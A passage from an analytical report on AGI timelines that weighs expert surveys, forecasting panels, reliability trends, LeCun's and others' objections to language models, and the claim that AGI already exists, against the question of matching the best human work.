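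The order of the questions may well matter a lot. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The jobs respondents named also suggest that they weren't mostly thinking of physical work. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media together 39. AI researchers thought jobs like their own would be among the hardest to automate, and models have since become especially good at programming.

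People who quote only 2042 or only 2098 are choosing a question wording as much as reporting a forecast. Researchers who noticed the conflict would have to change at least one of the dates, and the survey doesn't show which. For the question of range and depth, it is reasonable to give HLMI somewhat more weight because it is about the work itself. But the same researchers could easily have given a date much later than 2042 if they had first spent a minute thinking about particular poems, proofs and experiments.

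### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points and can misrepresent an individual's answers. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors make little difference to the overall result.

Averaging everyone's curves matters more, especially for occupations. At least half of the 2023 respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years put the chance of full automation within 50 years at 10% or lower. For dates such as 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people near zero and another near certainty. Suppose five people are almost sure that full automation will be feasible by 2100 and five are almost sure that it won't. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance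 by 2100, though none of the ten thinks the odds are even. The dates of 2116 and 2098 probably reflect a split between two groups more than a shared expectation. Respondents are less divided about HLMI.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations and take the median respondent's probability for each year, though he has little confidence that the median is better than the mean. On the 2023 answers, his method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. He advises against reporting a single year, which seems right given how widely the answers vary.

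### A panel and a prediction site

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025.
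- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date is 2047.

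News stories usually leave out the "if" in the experts' forecasts. If we treat the experts' figures as one person's beliefs, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at around 2057. But the chance by 2039 is still about 20%, so even this panel thinks it could happen within the next 13 years.

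The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, critics objected that FRI had reported an earlier forecast of this kind as the probability of the event itself. FRI then reworded the result, the reader says. The two probabilities could differ greatly for AGI, since experts might argue for years about whether an existing system qualifies.

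FRI's definition sets a high bar for range, since one occupation that AI can't yet match is enough to delay AGI, but a much lower bar for depth. A system could write better than nine in ten professional novelists and still fall far short of the best. (A footnote in FRI's summary instead mentions "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard.) So if the panel is right about AGI, matching the best human work in every field could take even longer.

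Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, with close to 2,000 forecasters on each question. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts have gone from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions that include robotics. Differing definitions must explain some of the 18-year gap between Metaculus and FRI's experts. The harder Metaculus question requires a system to pass fixed tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics, and a system could pass them all and still be worse than a good professional at many jobs.

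### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, gave one of the best-known arguments that useful agents are about ten years away. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why they would take so long. Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or an intern, and said companies didn't give agents an intern's work because the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought all these problems were solvable but difficult.

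Patel asked Karpathy why it would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and that on average "it just feels like a decade". He had also seen researchers try to build complete agents too early. At OpenAI he had worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It succeeded too rarely to learn anything, and he now thinks the project needed a language model first. His forecast assumes that other missing pieces will turn up in the same way.

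Within two months, Karpathy had changed his mind about agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He still complained that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reported that in February he described an agent that had finished a weekend's work in 30 minutes, but said that agents still needed people for direction, judgement and taste.

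By October 2026 he was saying that advanced agents could do in weeks what might have taken experienced professionals years. He wrote that a small group of professionals was feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most saw only a modest benefit (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

Karpathy has clearly dropped the main premise of his argument, that agents don't work. None of these later statements gives a new date for AGI, so it would be wrong to cite him now as expecting it around 2035, or to assign him an earlier date. The weaknesses in judgement and taste that he was still describing in February matter a great deal for depth, though, because those qualities are most of what a good novelist or mathematician contributes.

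### Learning on the job

The lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience, is the obstacle that people who expect long timelines mention most. A language model's adjustable numbers stop changing when developers finish training it. Anything it learns from a user afterwards has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and is lost when the conversation ends.

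Karpathy compares the knowledge in a model's parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Patel illustrated the difference for him with the version of Llama 3 that has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it can store about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes, or 35 million times as much. This calculation measures storage, not understanding, but it helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter in its context window and be vague about the same book from memory.

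A company can't easily fix this by training the model further on each day's work. Neural networks usually need many examples to learn, and training on new material tends to damage older abilities. People do much better. A new employee who makes a serious mistake once will usually remember it, and a mathematician can spend years becoming familiar with a single problem. If deep work depends on building up knowledge slowly like this, a model that starts every project at the same level will struggle to do it.

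The strongest reply is that agents became useful without continual learning. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that, as far as he can tell, there was no progress on continual learning before the breakthrough of December 2025. More computation and reinforcement learning had made models less likely to make a mistake at each step. Agents can also keep written notes and reread them, and developers can train each new model on the work of earlier ones.

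But these substitutes have limits. Someone with no long-term memory and an excellent diary could run a project for a week, but would find it hard to become a better writer over ten years. Wiblin also looks at experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork, and he thinks models still struggle with such complicated work. The December breakthrough showed that a model can do a day's programming without continual learning, but it is much weaker evidence about work that takes people years.

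### How fast reliability improves

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a job of 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job 90% of the time. Wiblin recalls that in 2025 many people in the industry thought AI might have to become 100 times as reliable before it could do important jobs.

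Time horizons suggest that high reliability needn't take decades. If a model's mistakes come at a constant rate, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% time horizon. To reach 99% on a task, it would then need a horizon about 69 times the task's length, which is about six more doublings than it needs to reach 50%. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months, so at that rate six doublings would take two years.

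This calculation is flawed because real failures are not spread evenly. If the rate of mistakes were constant, a model's horizon for 80% success would be 32% as long as its horizon for 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Wiblin says that the best models often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. If those tasks are at their 50% horizon, the ratio would be about 13–26%. He also reports a METR rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, however many attempts it gets.

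METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also too high, because the people it hired were new to the code they worked on. Wiblin thinks an employee who knows the software might take a tenth as long on some tasks. Correcting for the full factor of ten adds a little over three doublings, or about 13 months, to the forecast. Together, these corrections delay reliable automation by years, but they are unlikely to delay it until the 2050s unless the trend slows.

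Progress looks slower in ordinary office work. If the trend that Mertens and colleagues measured continues, models will still fail at some tasks in 2030, even when judged by a very low standard of quality.

Reliability may matter less for depth of thought than for jobs. An accountant who is right half the time is useless, but a mathematician who proves one important theorem in twenty attempts has had a great career. A model could likewise write 99 bad novels and one masterpiece, but it would need the judgement to recognise the masterpiece without a person's help.

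### Skills that nobody writes down

Pretraining can only teach a model what is in the text, and a lot of expertise isn't. An experienced editor may know that a chapter is too long before she can explain why. Readers of the finished novel see the shortened chapter, but not the pages she cut or her reasons for cutting them.

AI companies try to fill these gaps by paying doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this is a bad sign. The practice resembles the building of expert systems, when programmers tried to turn specialists' knowledge into rules by hand. By this argument, a model that could learn as people do would not need so many expensive examples, so the models must still lack something essential to learning.

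The need to buy examples from specialists may be a bad sign about the training method, but it may not be a good reason to expect long delays. A company pays for the examples once, and every copy of the model gains the skill. Finished books are also a source of skills they don't explain, since human novelists learn much of their craft from reading them. But buying examples works best for skills that ordinary specialists have and can explain, and the best writers can rarely explain what makes their work better than everyone else's.

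A related worry is that the most impressive results come from tasks where success can be checked. Wiblin says that frequent feedback on success seems to be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest, and that companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill. If so, AI could keep improving quickly at programming for years while making little progress in philosophy.

Mertens and colleagues' study is the best reply to this, because experienced workers, rather than an automatic test, judged the results. The tasks came from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and performance improved gradually across many kinds of work. If progress came only where computers can check the answers, success should have jumped on some groups of tasks and stayed flat on others, but the study found little sign of this. Progress is therefore not confined to checkable tasks, but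 the study required only a low standard of quality, so the worry remains for literature and philosophy.

### What the autumn of 2026 changed

Most of these forecasts are older than METR's study of Anthropic. The latest AI Impacts answers come from December 2024, and FRI's panel finished in May 2026. The panel already seemed to be underestimating progress. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and Mythos had almost reached that before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters have generally underestimated the pace of progress over the past 18 months, as Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

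Doubling the pace of progress would shorten long timelines a lot but not eliminate them. For someone who in 2026 expected AGI in 2050, the remaining 24 years of progress would take 12, moving the date to 2038. This assumes that the pace stays doubled and that the speedup applies to continual learning and judgement as much as to well-specified tasks. The adjustment should be smaller if the speedup is weaker for those abilities, and larger if a strong feedback loop increases it.

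Some well-informed people still expect a fairly long wait. In late November, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doesn't think current models are weak, and he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store in 2027. He and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips is fixed. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, at some point in the next three years, this will produce about ten years of progress in six months, because he thinks the evidence for it is too thin. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is automated.

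Erdil and Kokotajlo can agree about what models lack in 2026 and still disagree about how long the gaps will last. Erdil's view seems to fit the evidence on the feedback loop at least as well as Kokotajlo's, but Erdil's own median is only 14 years away. Anyone defending a date in the 2050s or later now has to argue that the missing abilities are much harder to find than anything researchers have found since 2018.

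A small survey from October suggests that many researchers think something is missing. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% said current methods are enough.

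## The case that language models cannot get there alone

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this about language models has no reason to predict a year when they will match the best human work. On this view, machines may still match that work, but the date depends on when researchers add whatever language models lack.

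The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, so the arguments behind this view matter more than the percentage. Scaling means using more computation and data with existing methods, and a researcher could call that insufficient while expecting one small improvement to be enough. The researchers also answered before agents became good at programming in December 2025.

### Errors that compound

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models, raising $1.03 billion, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He has money at stake, as Amodei does on the other side, but he made the same case years before he founded the company.

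Researchers call language models autoregressive because they produce each token from the ones before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called such models "doomed" because their errors compound. The reasoning is the same as for a long job in which every step carries a small risk, but LeCun applies it to single tokens. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing can repair the error, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

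*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance. In his original posts, reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training could reduce *e* but said it could never eliminate the problem. He still called these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

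The algebra is correct, so any objection has to be to the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

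The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model on track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability *r* at each step. In the long run it goes wrong as often as it recovers, so the share of time it spends on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 0.001 and *r* at only 0.01, that share is about 91%, and it stays there however long the answer gets.

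But a model may never notice some of its errors. If it makes one error per 1,000 steps and fixes 99 out of 100, it leaves an average of one permanent error per 100,000 steps. It then has about a 90% chance of finishing 10,000 steps without a permanent error, but only a 0.005% chance of finishing a million. Correction lets the model write answers 100 times as long with the same reliability, but their length is still limited.

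This makes LeCun's argument much weaker in mathematics, where a program can catch every invalid step, than in literature. But a few dull sentences don't ruin a novel the way one false step ruins a proof, and a model can reread and revise a draft just as an author can, which the formula doesn't account for.

Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that reliability depends on these "key" tokens. But concentrating errors in key tokens helps only if their number grows more slowly than the text. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, all errors fall on them, and the average error rate across all tokens is still 0.001. Each key token then fails about 1.1% of the time, and the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without an error is still below 0.005%. The paper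 offers slower growth in key tokens as a hypothesis and does not measure it on any benchmark.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly ties failure to the number of hard decisions rather than length. Multiplying long numbers by hand is a bad case because every step is a hard decision. A long novel probably contains more hard decisions than a short one, but far fewer hard decisions than words.

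Errors can also depend on each other in ways that lower accuracy further. On repetitive tasks, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when the text they are given includes their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but it was reduced when models wrote out their working before answering.

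So the formula describes neither the good cases nor the bad ones very well. Under the formula, an error rate of 0.001 per token halves the chance of success about every 700 tokens, yet agents that finish a day's programming write far more than that. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the argument more rigorously, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

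LeCun favours energy-based models, which give a whole answer a single score instead of choosing one token at a time. This avoids compounding errors, but *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning the scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. LeCun would do without the probabilities, but his system would still have to find a good answer among all those candidates.

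### World models

LeCun's wider argument is about what language models learn from. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A machine with a good world model could compare many actions before taking any, so it could plan in situations it had never encountered.

LeCun thinks that machines will have to learn such models largely from video and other sensory data, and that predicting tokens is the wrong approach. He explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a network can assign a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next frame of a video. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified description of what it observes and predicts the next description. It leaves out unpredictable details, much as physicists can use the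 gas laws to predict pressure without tracking each molecule.

LeCun thinks much of science consists of finding the right description. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which was hard to explain until astronomers described the Earth as another planet going round the Sun. Finding such a description is transformational creativity in Boden's sense, so a model that could never do it would lack full depth in science. But LeCun's argument is mostly about pixels, whereas Copernicus worked with geometry and tables of planetary positions, which can easily be written as text.

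LeCun also compares how much data language models and children take in. His 2024 slides put a language model's training text at 20 terabytes and what a child sees by the age of four at 1,100 terabytes, over 50 times as much. A later version, in Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, gives about 60 terabytes for the model and nearly 100 for the child, less than twice as much. The gap shrank partly because models now train on more text, but mostly because the estimate of what the optic nerves carry fell from 20 megabytes a second to 2.

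Even the larger ratio would prove little about the highest forms of thought. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight when he was about a year old and later held Newton's former chair of mathematics at Cambridge. The volume of visual data therefore can't be what matters, though his case doesn't show that text is enough, because he could still touch things and move around.

LeCun prefers evidence from physical tasks. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive as well as a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One user answered that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. LeCun's reply doesn't address the proof, whether or not it is correct, and driving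 is not one of the fields of thought this report considers.

His view of what language models can do has changed. The 2024 slides listed mathematics, reasoning and tool use among the things they were not good for. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that they did very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A month earlier, he had told an audience in Paris that they were still not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. These statements are consistent, but the Paris claim is now mainly about the physical world. It is a serious objection to forecasts that cover every human task, and perhaps to those about laboratory science, but a much weaker objection to forecasts about theorems and philosophy.

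### Language and thought

A different argument comes from neuroscience. In a 2024 commentary in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is primarily a tool for communication, not for thought. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* describes an essay in which the writer Benjamin Riley uses their evidence against language models. Brain scans show that people use different regions for mathematics and for language. People who have lost their language through brain damage can often still solve mathematical problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand what others feel. Riley concludes that better models of language will not become models of thought, however many data centres companies build.

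LeCun said in 2024 that language models at best approximate Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two parts of the brain involved in language.

This evidence is good, but it is about human brains, which divide up their work in a way that a network learning to predict text does not. When a person writes a proof, the language areas of the brain may put it into words, but other areas work it out, and the text contains the results of both. Predicting the last line of a proof takes more than grammar, so training also favours whatever helps the network predict the mathematics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in 2023, saying that a network learning to predict text is "learning a world model".

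A network trained to predict proofs might find shortcuts that work for most of them without following any. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, which Fedorenko wrote with Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others, reported that models had become very good at the rules of language but were inconsistent at using it to reason. Reasoning often required further training or connections to other software, and developers have since added a great deal of both.

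The research is most useful as a warning that fluent prose is poor evidence that a model has thought well, since language and thought can occur separately in people. A correct proof of a new theorem is much better evidence. Riley says a model can only remix the vocabulary in its training data, but human mathematicians also define most of their new concepts using old words.

### Uneven ability

Most people who can solve hard mathematical problems can also solve easy ones, but this isn't reliably true of language models. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that succeed at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at primary-school problems, or that answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is reworded.

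In one of her examples, from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, since their size doesn't affect the count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

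Sutskever is optimistic about prediction, but he told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the examples. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, because contest results that took so much practice are a poor guide to anything else.

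LeCun thinks buying examples from experts can't solve this problem, because the number of rare questions is endless. A model that looked brilliant on common questions can still fail at something very basic.

The usual reply is that a model doesn't need to generalise as well as a person if it has seen far more examples. A doctor who has read every published case can diagnose most patients by comparing them with earlier ones. This may be enough for most paid work, and it fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that models improve gradually across many kinds of task. Uneven ability also doesn't limit how far a model can progress, since its weakest skills can improve along with its strongest.

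That reply is less convincing for depth. The best work in a field is often unlike earlier work, so it requires the ability that Sutskever says is weak. More training examples can't supply a style that no author has used, and reinforcement learning helps little when no program can score the attempts.

Poor generalisation seems to me the hardest of these objections to dismiss, partly because Sutskever helped build the systems he criticises. But it is an observation about existing models, and a better training method could make it outdated.

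### A formula for creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims that there is a mathematical limit to how creative a language model can be. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Creative Behavior*, he calculated that limit as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he places at the boundary between amateur and professional work. He told the University of South Australia (2025) that an LLM "never will" produce something truly original and effective, though he limits the claim to current designs.

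Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the reasoning. A creative product must be both effective and novel, so Cropley multiplies the two:

*C* = *E* × *N*.

He then argues that in a language model, effectiveness and novelty work against each other. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is probable, and for the same reason it isn't novel. "Red wrench" is novel but makes no sense. If novelty is simply whatever effectiveness leaves over, *N* = 1 − *E*, and so

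*C* = *E*(1 − *E*) = *E* − *E*².

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2*E*, which is zero when *E* is one half. Creativity is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If "mat" has an effectiveness of 0.9, its creativity is 0.09.

The ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that *N* = 1 − *E*. If a word could be fully effective and fully novel, the maximum would be 1. Information theory usually measures the surprise of a word with probability *p* as −log *p*, which is also the penalty in pretraining. If effectiveness is *p* and novelty is −log *p*, their product peaks at about 0.37 with natural logarithms, when *p* is also about 0.37, and at about 0.53 with logarithms to base 2. There is no obvious reason to match any of these numbers to a level of human skill.

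The formula also isn't specific to machines. A language model can assign a probability to every word in *Hamlet*, and if probability measures effectiveness, no word in the play can score above 0.25 either. To exempt Shakespeare, Cropley has to judge human effectiveness by something other than probability, such as how well a line works in the scene, but readers can judge a machine's line the same way.

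The argument is weaker when applied to whole works instead of single words. If a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the probability of the whole passage is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. If effectiveness means probability, the passage has almost none, and neither do the competent emails that models write. If effectiveness instead means how good the passage is, it doesn't have to fall as novelty rises. "To be, or not to be" consists entirely of very common words, and its originality lay in how Shakespeare used them.

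Experiments also suggest that novel wording and creativity are only loosely related. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared readers' judgements of creativity with the novelty of short runs of words. Readers were more likely to call unusual wording creative, but many of the expressions they called creative used familiar wording, and the vast majority of the most unusual wordings did not strike them as creative. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) varied a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, and found that temperature correlated only weakly with the novelty of the model's stories.

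Cropley may still be right that the models of 2025 wrote less creatively than good authors. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, human expressions were significantly more likely to be creative than those of GPT-5 or Claude 4.1. But later models could close that measured gap, and his formula doesn't show that they can't.

Cropley also assumes that a model picks words by simple sampling and that its probabilities reflect past text. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems may give a high probability to a step that no mathematician has ever written, because steps like it led to proofs in training. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, a businessperson replying to Cropley described creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". A system that writes a thousand openings and keeps the best does both.

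### Whether the criticism still applies

Systems in 2026 differ greatly from the ones LeCun first criticised. He said in 2024 that a language model does a fixed amount of computation between input and output, which is no longer true of models that write out long chains of reasoning. LeCun says systems that generate many candidate outputs and use another network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Mitchell likewise says chatbots are "not simply language models", because developers add so much training and software.

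The critics were largely right about pure text predictors, since pretraining alone didn't produce agents that can do a day's programming. But hardly any forecaster is asking about pure text predictors, and the term "language model" usually includes systems with further training. The useful question for the forecast is how far developers have already gone in adding what LeCun asked for.

| What LeCun says is missing | The nearest thing in 2026 systems | What they still lack |
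|---|---|---|
| A world model learned from the senses | Knowledge of the world from text, images and video | Learning about cause and effect by acting in the physical world |
| Persistent memory | Notes that an agent saves and rereads | Lasting changes to the network from experience |
| Planning by search | Long working, and a choice among several attempts | Search over abstract descriptions instead of strings of tokens |

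LeCun calls the present form of search "very primitive", and says that people search among abstract ideas rather than sentences. He may be right that searching among abstract ideas would work better. But to show that language models can't match the best human work without it, he would have to identify a kind of work that can't be done by searching through words and symbols, and nearly all his examples are physical.

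The developers' additions have also left the text-predicting network at the centre of the system. If more additions of this kind are enough to match the full range and depth of human thought, people will probably say that language models did it. If the breakthrough comes from something like JEPA, with language as a minor component, LeCun will have been right about the route, even if the breakthrough comes soon.

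Someone who accepts LeCun's view need not expect a long wait. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, though he gives no definite date for AMI's first world model. Sutskever, in the same interview in which he complained about generalisation, guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

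## The case that they are already there

About a fifth of the researchers Cybernews questioned in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. The best-known argument for that view appeared in *Nature* in February. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. All four worked at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and data science.

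Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already made this claim about earlier language models. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was general even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards, and a language model could likewise be general while doing much of its work badly.

### The argument and its evidence

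Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, says they look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means strong performance within those domains rather than superficial engagement.

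Their "breadth" is close to what this report means by range, but their "depth" sets a much lower bar than the best human work. A good doctoral student in chemistry performs strongly but is nowhere near the best chemist alive.

They don't think any single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
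- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any humans reach it either.

### One person or all of humanity

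The central step in the argument is that machines should be held to the same standard as people. Nobody is an expert in everything, and even a great mathematician may write dull prose. If general intelligence required matching the best humans in every field, no person would have it. But people do have it, so the requirement must be wrong, and it would be unfair to apply it only to machines. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

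This step resolves an ambiguity in the definition. "The tasks that a human can do" could mean the tasks that one person can do, or every task that someone somewhere can do. Only the first meaning lets individual people count as generally intelligent, so if the aim is to decide who or what has general intelligence, Chen and colleagues are right to prefer it.

The forecast about the full range and depth of human thought uses the second meaning. It compares models with the best novelist at novels and the best mathematician at theorems, and no one person has to be both. That would be an unfair test of whether something is intelligent, but it is a good question about what models can produce. A model that was better than 99% of the people in every field would have a range no human has ever had. But in a field with a million practitioners, 10,000 would still be better than the model, probably including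 everyone whose work people will read in a century.

So someone can accept the whole argument and still think models are decades away from matching the best human work. The third tier, which Chen and colleagues set aside, is much closer to what the forecast is about, but it covers only science.

One can also resist the argument on its own terms, since people may count as generally intelligent partly because of what they can learn. A mathematician who can't write a legal brief could go to law school and learn to write one in several years. When a language model can't do something, its developers usually have to train a new version. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the terminology instead, arguing that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. It also questions whether they are asking a useful question at all.

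### Objections from philosophers

Chen and colleagues also answer a list of standard objections, and several philosophers discussed their answers in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

One objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story objects that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so it was odd to accuse critics of "anthropocentric bias" for counting human movement. He seems to be right, but the point matters little for literature or mathematics.

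Another objection is that models don't set their own goals. The reply is that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered when someone asked. Will Conner thought this reply was far too quick, since general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. The objection is stronger when applied to depth, because choosing a good problem is a large part of originality, and even an oracle that answered every question correctly would leave that choice to the people asking.

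They respond to the complaint that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one. That is true of a finished skill, but it doesn't address Sutskever's worry about work unlike any of the training examples.

They respond to the objection that models make false statements by saying that people have false memories too. A commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers she is unsure of, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. "Unpredictable" is probably too strong, but a model working alone does need a way to identify which of its ideas are reliable.

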